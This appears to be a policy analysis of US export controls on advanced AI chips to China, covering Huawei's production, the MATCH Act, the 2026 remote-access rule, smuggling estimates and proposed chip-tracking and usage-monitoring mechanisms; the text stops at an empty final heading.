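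The November 2026 rule leaves foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. The rule makes another case like Sophgo's less likely. It also pushes more Chinese designers towards SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for the same production lines.

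### What China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 805,000. Part of the difference may come from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, which it could turn into finished chips without new production at SMIC. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026.

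Comparing chip output requires both the number of chips and their performance. Somala and Bye (2026) combine these for Epoch AI in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's 2025 roadmap gave the Ascend 950 a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, or 22% of the B200's. If that ratio held for everything the two companies sell, a 25-fold gap in compute would mean that Nvidia was making five or six chips for every one of Huawei's.

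Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting far more of them into one system, which uses more electricity. In September 2026 it moved up its schedule for the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

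SMIC makes Ascend dies with a 7-nanometre process. In December 2025, the research firm TechInsights found that SMIC was also making phone chips with a finer process, though not as fine as TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the yield figures in the press come from unnamed sources, so they deserve less trust than measurements of finished chips.

Memory may now limit Huawei's chip production more than SMIC does. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, not even CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory. Huawei ships chips with HBM that it brands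 as its own, but it hasn't disclosed who makes the memory.

*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Huawei asked prospective customers for the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM, which suggests that the company did not have enough. Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom memory design in February 2027 with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the latest standard. A wider connection could let slower memory dies deliver the same total speed, but Huawei would still need a factory that can stack them reliably in large numbers.

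Chinese lithography is further behind. If ASML's machines in Chinese factories broke down for good, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years, according to ChinaTalk. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

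Market share can overstate the strength of China's AI chip industry. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of their home market for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But that share also rises when imports fall because the US or Chinese government blocks Nvidia's sales, so it can reach 90% while Chinese developers are still short of chips.

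### What the MATCH Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is meant to close the gaps in equipment sales and servicing. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026, and it is now part of the defence bill. As originally written, it would deny every immersion machine to Chinese-owned factories, whatever kind of chip they make. It would also cover the machines that make through-silicon vias, which CXMT needs for HBM.

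The original bill would replace controls on particular factories with controls on whole companies. It covers any plant that SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, the flash-memory maker YMTC or the foundry Hua Hong owns or has ever owned, along with those of their subsidiaries, affiliates and joint-venture partners. Past ownership counts because a company could otherwise transfer a plant to a new owner and keep buying. The bill also covers Chinese toolmakers, which would cut them off from American parts. It would exempt plants in China that foreign companies already own. Its definition of servicing includes remote help, software updates and training.

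Under this text, allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would claim authority over any of their machines that contained controlled American content, however little. The committee's revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows 240 days and replaces outright denial with a presumption of denial. Both versions would expire after five years. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that even the softened December text would ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy today.

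Supporters say the current arrangement punishes American companies without stopping China. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, cites Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who argues that unequal rules for foreign suppliers undermine the controls. He favours working with allies first and extending US jurisdiction only if that fails.

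The Dutch government objects to the second step. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and said Europe must decide its own economic future, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

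Their resistance has a precedent. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington gave way within months. According to ChinaTalk, the comparison is imperfect because the United States has negotiated over chip machines for years and the Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security.

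ASML also has a lot of money at stake, because China provides about a fifth of its revenue. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales, compared with total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion. But Morningstar added that demand is strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines in its estimate elsewhere.

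ASML argues that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). This is plausible for etching and deposition, where a factory could soon switch to a Chinese supplier. It is less convincing for lithography, because China is already trying hard to replace ASML and would still lack the decades of experience it needs.

### Do machine controls last longer than chip controls?

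So far, export controls on chipmaking machines have worked better than controls on chips. Nvidia got around the first chip threshold within weeks, and the US government has since reversed its policy on the H20 and H200. The EUV ban has lasted seven years, and no Chinese factory is known to have made a commercial chip with EUV. An EUV machine is also much harder to smuggle than a chip, because it fills several cargo planes and needs constant maintenance by its manufacturer.

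But lithography machines already sold keep working for decades, while an AI chip is outdated in a few years. As a rough calculation, suppose a 7-nanometre wafer needs 35 immersion exposures and one machine completes 4,000 exposures a day. That machine can process about 42,000 wafers a year. Each wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies. At a yield of 40%, the machine's yearly output is 1.3 million good dies, enough for about 670,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. In practice, the work is spread over several machines that also make other chips, but the lithography for all of Huawei's planned 2026 output of 910Cs would still take only a handful of machines, and China has far more.

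A ban on further immersion machines therefore comes too late to stop China making 7-nanometre AI chips, though it could limit how far SMIC expands. Cutting off parts and servicing could reduce current production if Chinese substitutes fail. The HBM control is effective now but may not last as long as the EUV ban, because CXMT already makes ordinary memory in large volumes and mainly has to master stacking. The EUV ban is likely to hold until about 2030, judging by the state of the Shenzhen prototype. It depends on ASML and the Dutch government, which have both kept to it so far, so Washington has reason to be careful about how hard it pushes the Dutch over older machines.

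## Can a rival be stopped from renting chips abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them. Its engineers in Beijing could send data and code to a Malaysian data centre run by a non-Chinese operator and get back a trained model. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that it was not illegal for such data centres to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

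These rentals are probably large. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, while ChinaTalk estimates that they can use about an eighth. A rough comparison of the two estimates suggests that these companies may get as much compute from rented and smuggled chips as from their own.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

Export controls apply when an item is moved, and renting out a chip remotely doesn't move it. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly, allowing a company to let foreigners use a program on its American server as long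 as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

After November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a server full of H100s because of its Chinese ownership, but it could rent the same server from a nearby data centre without one.

Even the rule on buying was uncertain for a while. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some sellers wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it had not. CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that BIS had stopped enforcing only the controls on sales that did not involve companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. But the guidance also let genuine data-centre operators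 keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", and it placed no new limits on renting.

BIS had addressed training once before, in a May 2025 policy statement on chips used to train AI models (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The statement concerned training that would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so it did not affect a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot.

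### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It restricts rentals by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

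Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Some press accounts got this wrong, including the summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which describes restrictions on sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". A rule covering only data centres inside China would add little, because chips going there already needed a licence.

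The control also applies after the original sale. Suppose a Thai operator bought 5,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. That change of use needs a licence, even if, as Morrison Foerster notes, the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. The control also covers foreign-made servers that contain American chips, however small the American share of the server's value.

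Operators that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Garekar wrongly says the whole rule starts after 90 days. An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is a weaker sanction than an order to stop, but it could ruin a business that depends on buying each new generation of chips.

The rule separately requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The exemption for companies with US headquarters depends on regular reports, which are monthly according to Stan. The exemption does not cover the remote-access control, so the supplier of an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if that company rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or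 tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The threshold is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or 333 of the newer B200s. The B200s would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, while the H100s and their servers would draw about a megawatt before cooling. Malaysia's trade minister puts the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). One small hall in a typical centre could therefore exceed the threshold.

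A frontier training cluster is far larger. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the biggest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the US developer xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 that year. Meta's training run took about 31 million chip-hours. 760 H100s would take more than four and a half years to do the same work.

But a developer that trains efficiently could still do a lot with 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or just under two months. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. A developer under the threshold could therefore train a model that was strong two years ago, or run many smaller experiments, but could not train a competitive frontier model.

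The limit applies to the total that a data centre provides to all such customers, so ten Chinese companies can't each rent 700 H100s in the same building. BIS also combines the totals of data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

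A developer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. The 7,000 chips would be useful for experiments or for serving users, but training one model on all of them would be much harder because the connections between distant sites are slow. Some training methods require sites to exchange results only occasionally. Researchers have used these methods to train models with about 10 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. If the methods improve, a limit per data centre will restrict training less. It is also unclear whether BIS would treat the sites as linked when the customer, rather than the operators, connects them.

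### What operators must know about their customers

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking a data centre whom it serves. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

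In practice, an operator has to trace the ownership of each large customer up to the ultimate parent, find out where that parent is headquartered, and add up the compute that all such customers use. For a listed company like Alibaba, this takes minutes. It is much harder if the customer is a new company in Singapore whose owner is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where the public can't look up the shareholders. The real owner can also use nominees to hold the shares or sit on the board.

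A Chinese developer could also go through a company it doesn't own, such as an independent Singaporean firm that rents the chips and sublets them. The rule covers compute provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so it still applies, but the operator has to notice the subletting. A customer's size can be a clue, since a company with five employees rarely needs 2,000 H100s. Operators can also check who pays the bills and where users log in, though users can easily hide their location. They can ban subletting in the contract and require customers to name the end users.

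The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Under a test based on headquarters, such a move could put a company outside the control even if its founders and much of its staff are Chinese. If BIS looked at founders or staff instead, it would restrict many companies with no connection to the Chinese state, and operators would have to judge customers by nationality.

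### Telling training from ordinary use

BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but the rule covers almost any use above the threshold and does not require proof of training. The exception is commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. Garekar gives the online retailer Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations as examples of businesses that could benefit. An operator that relies on this exception needs to know how its customer uses the chips.

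A cloud provider can learn a good deal about how a customer is using its chips without reading the customer's data. When several copies of a model with 70 billion weights train side by side, they have to combine their corrections to every weight after each step. At two bytes per correction, that is 140 gigabytes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. A chatbot's reply takes up a few kilobytes. A large training run therefore produces heavy, regular traffic between chips and little traffic with the outside world. It also draws power steadily day and night and saves huge files at intervals in case of a crash. Chips that serve users are busier at some hours than others and send out a stream of small messages.

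These signs work less well for checking the recommender exception, because developers also train recommender systems on large groups of chips. ByteDance, for example, develops both recommender systems and language models, and could in principle switch rented chips from one to the other overnight. Reinforcement learning makes the signs even less reliable, because so much of it consists of generating text.

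Operators could ask for more evidence, such as software logs or an outside audit of the customer's code. Customers would resist, because many choose a cloud provider partly on the promise that it won't look at their work. Operators can detect a large, undisguised training run quite reliably, but they have much weaker grounds to certify that a customer with thousands of chips never trains a language model.

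### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The new rule includes claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The operators have a strong general defence because BIS had said since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was outside its regulations. Wiley concludes that before November the controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a licence.

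Some deals could still have been illegal. If an operator was only a front for a Chinese company, the seller was in effect supplying that company, which had required a licence since 2023. A project could also have broken the rules if the parties knew it would support military intelligence.

The government's failure to enforce its own rule makes the dispute harder to settle. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for most large chip shipments to Malaysia, but it went unenforced for eighteen months while it was still law. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The government would find it hard to punish a company for relying on BIS's public promise not to enforce the rule.

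The question matters for the February deadline because an operator that applies for a licence has to describe the service it already provides. If it thinks BIS might treat that service as a past violation, it has a reason to drop its Chinese customers quietly instead of applying.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule covers shipments of chips and changes in their use, and the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS no explicit power over remote access. That makes the rule awkward to apply to existing rentals, which involve no new shipment or change of use. The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia is never exported, so a Chinese company could apparently rent thousands of chips there without anyone needing a licence under the rule.

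The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access, which roughly means the use of a controlled item over a network by certain foreign persons who are somewhere else. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The act would allow BIS to require licences but would not oblige it to. According to McGuire, the defence bill negotiated in December would make them mandatory.

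Congress would also have to decide how much American cloud companies should know about their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large models. It had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS has few people to check what happens in foreign data centres. In 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Inspections also need the host government's cooperation.

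Enforcement can be slow, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows. US officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China, which it denies. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that BIS inspected the company's goods and documents in June 2025. The United States added Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection.

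Lack of staff does not fully explain this delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department, the lead agency, had not. The government acted soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the remote-access rule as the first policy response to that scandal.

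The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to interpret the rule, judge applications and investigate violations, so a lack of enthusiasm at BIS could weaken the rule considerably.

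The rule can still change behaviour without many inspections, because large operators need Nvidia's next chips and their lenders want to be sure of the supply. Samuel Tan, a Malaysian property consultant, told Mustaffa that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply, could struggle to find funding. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted by AsiaOne, expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would.

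The rule will probably end most large, open rentals to well-known Chinese companies unless BIS licenses them, because such deals are easy to identify and the operators have a lot to lose. Small rentals can continue legally. Whether hidden rentals continue will depend on how carefully operators check their customers, and an operator that has already bought all the chips it needs has less reason to be careful.

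### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. He also offered to help the US check companies there. On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology.

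Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to the 2025 figures that Tham cites. Most went straight to other countries, so inspecting Singapore's data centres would miss them. Cooperation between Singapore and the United States has also been uneven. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over the American server supplier Super Micro.

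Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US rules on AI chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani also planned to ask Washington how the rules apply to services for third parties. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Malaysia told operators not to host the seven listed entities, lease space to them or provide them with services.

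On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The list would help customs officers find chips that leave the country illegally, but it wouldn't show who uses the chips that stay, which Malaysia needs to know to enforce the remote-access rule. Only the data centres have that information, and Malaysia would have to require them to collect it and hand it over.

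On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a US condition that American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own market. Both statements were about making chips, so they don't show whether Malaysia would itself limit what its data centres rent to Chinese customers.

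## Can chips be tracked and their use monitored?

BIS licenses a chip for a particular buyer and place, but the buyer can move it after delivery. Officials call it diversion when a legally sold chip reaches a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. Smuggling is one form of diversion. Two kinds of technical check could make diversion harder. One confirms where a chip is, and the other records or limits what it does.

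### How many chips reach China unlawfully?

The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about a third of China's compute, and about as much as the US developer xAI had at the time. Epoch's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch combined two separate estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so counting at either end should give roughly the same total.

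For its supply-side estimate, Epoch added up the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divided the result by the share of all smuggling that it thinks has come to light. This gave a central estimate of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

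Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Total smuggling would be 1.25 times the known amount if the true share is 80%, and ten times the known amount if it is 10%.

At the Chinese end, Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by their average sales. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them, but their claims about stock are hard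 to check. Over the whole period, this method gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch copied much of the CNAS method for counting dealers' sales.

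Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The gap could also exist because goods travelled through a third country.

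Direct documentary evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers.

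Large-scale smuggling is therefore very likely, but its exact size is unknown. Epoch calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents, yet its own model gives about a 5% chance of a total below 290,000.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Half of the known total comes from one case. US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth, all from April and May 2025, ended up in China. Prosecutors say the front company had no room to store or use so many servers, and that the defendants set out dummy servers for auditors to find. No court has yet ruled on these charges.

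Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026, is the next largest case. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing chips, about 50,000, are equivalent in computing power to about 111,000 H100s because most were newer models. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China, since they could be elsewhere and Megaspeed denies diverting any.

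A statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The New York Times had reported that Commerce's inquiry stopped after Nvidia intervened, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) instead attributes the pause to the Justice Department, and says nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November.

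The proven cases are smaller. One plea deal, for example, involved a company called Hao Global and 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. According to the joint statement, six smuggling investigations under the current administration have involved 17 defendants.

Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By December 2026 Huang, who had resigned and then returned to the job, was telling the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

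### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A chip's internet address is poor evidence of where it is, because the owner can route traffic through another country. Satellite positioning rarely works inside a data centre, and an owner can feed the receiver a false signal. The leading proposal uses something the owner can't fake, which is that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

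1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key, a secret number stored in its silicon that it never gives out.
3. The server checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip. Only the chip with the matching private key could have produced the signature.
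4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

The signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, it can be at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km away, because the signal has to go there and back. The nearest part of mainland China is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in mainland China. In practice the chip is probably within 400 km, since light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, but the 600 km limit holds even if someone uses a faster radio link.

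A smuggler can't beat the test by leaving a computer in Singapore to forward the challenge to China. The computer doesn't have the key needed to answer, and forwarding the challenge takes time.

But the chip also needs time to sign its reply. If the check allows a delay of 4 milliseconds and signing takes 3, only 1 millisecond is left for the signal's round trip, so a chip more than about 100 km away by fibre will fail even if it is where its owner says it is. Engineers can avoid this by having the chip immediately return a short answer, based on a secret it has already committed to, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

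Much of the technology needed to track chips already exists. Nvidia's H100 contains a private key that customers use to confirm they are running their work on a genuine chip. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology is already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

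### What a fast reply does not prove

The method can show that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because busy networks and indirect cable routes add delay. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Hainan or from a badly connected data centre in Malaysia. The verifier therefore needs trusted servers close to most of the places where buyers install chips.

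Tim Fist, a former engineer, says the method can identify the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. This is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip replied within about 0.9 milliseconds. A chip in a Hanoi data centre might reply that quickly, but one a few hours' drive away would not.

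A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. A developer in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check, so these checks can't replace the customer checks that BIS requires for rentals.

A location check is hardest to interpret when the chip does not reply. The chip may have been smuggled to China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps offline for security. The check cannot stop a missing chip from working, so it deters smuggling only if the buyer faces consequences when chips do not reply. For example, the seller could refuse further orders until an inspector has seen those chips.

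Even so, regular checks would have drawn attention to both of the big cases much sooner. Fifty thousand missing chips would have stopped responding to them, and a dummy server can't sign a challenge. A front company might still disappear with its first delivery but would find it harder to get a second.

### Monitoring what a chip does

Governments might also want to detect or prevent the use of chips to train a frontier model. A function built into a chip or its firmware (the basic software that runs the chip) can report on or limit the chip's use. Researchers call this a hardware-enabled mechanism. Other methods observe the data centre from outside and don't need a special function in the chip.

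Metering means counting how much work each chip does. A training run as large as Meta's for Llama 3.1, about 31 million chip-hours, would show up on the meters even if the developer spread it over many sites. Meters could therefore close a gap in the rental rule, which sets its limit per data centre. But the total would not distinguish a training run from a popular chatbot, which could use just as many chip-hours.

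Workload classification is meant to tell these apart. A monitor can look at the software, or at the patterns of traffic and electricity use that cloud providers already see. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger test in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular points in training. An inspector then picks a random interval between copies, repeats that part of the training on trusted chips and compares the result with the developer's copy. This would expose a false account of a declared training run, but it would not reveal undeclared work.

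A government could also limit how chips connect. In a design that researchers at the think tank RAND described in 2024, each chip exchanges data at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips. Suppose the model with 70 billion weights has to send its 140 gigabytes of corrections between sets at every training step. This takes about a third of a second at 400 gigabytes a second, but 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second, which adds up to more than five months of waiting over 100,000 steps. The right size for a set is hard to choose, because Nvidia already sells racks of 72 linked chips for running large models, and a limit that allows this ordinary use would also allow a lot of training. Training methods that exchange results less often would weaken the limit further.

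An expiring licence would make a chip slow down or stop after a set time or number of operations unless the owner obtained a renewal. The owner could load the renewal from a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. Expiring licences would work much better than location checks against a chip that doesn't respond, because a smuggled chip's licence would eventually run out. They would also give whoever issues renewals a great deal of power over every legitimate customer.

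A chip with remote shut-off works until someone sends it a command to stop. This can be faster than waiting for a licence to run out, but a smuggler can avoid the command by keeping the chip offline.

Finally, an inspector can measure how much power a whole building uses. Ten thousand H100s and their servers draw about 13 megawatts before cooling. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s but the site uses 40 megawatts, the operator needs to explain the difference. Network monitoring adds evidence about where the data goes. Both methods work best on large sites and could easily miss a few hundred chips among ordinary servers.

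| Measure | Does it exist? | What would it take to add? | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Chips count their activity, but the owner controls the reports | Firmware for signed reports; a new chip for protected counters | Low in software, largely untested in hardware |
| Workload classification | Cloud providers can do it roughly | No change to the chip if done from outside | Fair for large, open training runs; low for disguised ones |
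| Limits on linking chips | Nvidia has sold chips with slower links, but not with fixed sets | Firmware for a weak version, probably a new chip for a strong one | Largely untested |
| Expiring licences | Intel has sold licences that unlock functions of server processors | A new chip with a protected counter or clock | Largely untested on AI chips |
| Remote shut-off | Nvidia says its chips have none | Firmware or a new chip | Low if the owner can keep the chip offline |
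| Power and network monitoring | Meters and network equipment exist | Equipment outside the chip | Fairly high for large sites if the inspector controls the meters |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the readiness of methods for monitoring chips. They rated data-centre-level monitoring and periodic inspections "high", meaning they saw no technological obstacle. They rated monitoring through software and through functions built into the chip "low", meaning the methods lack working prototypes or are not fully defined. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, so they have no obvious reason to understate what is possible. They call the ratings preliminary.

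### Can an owner defeat the controls?

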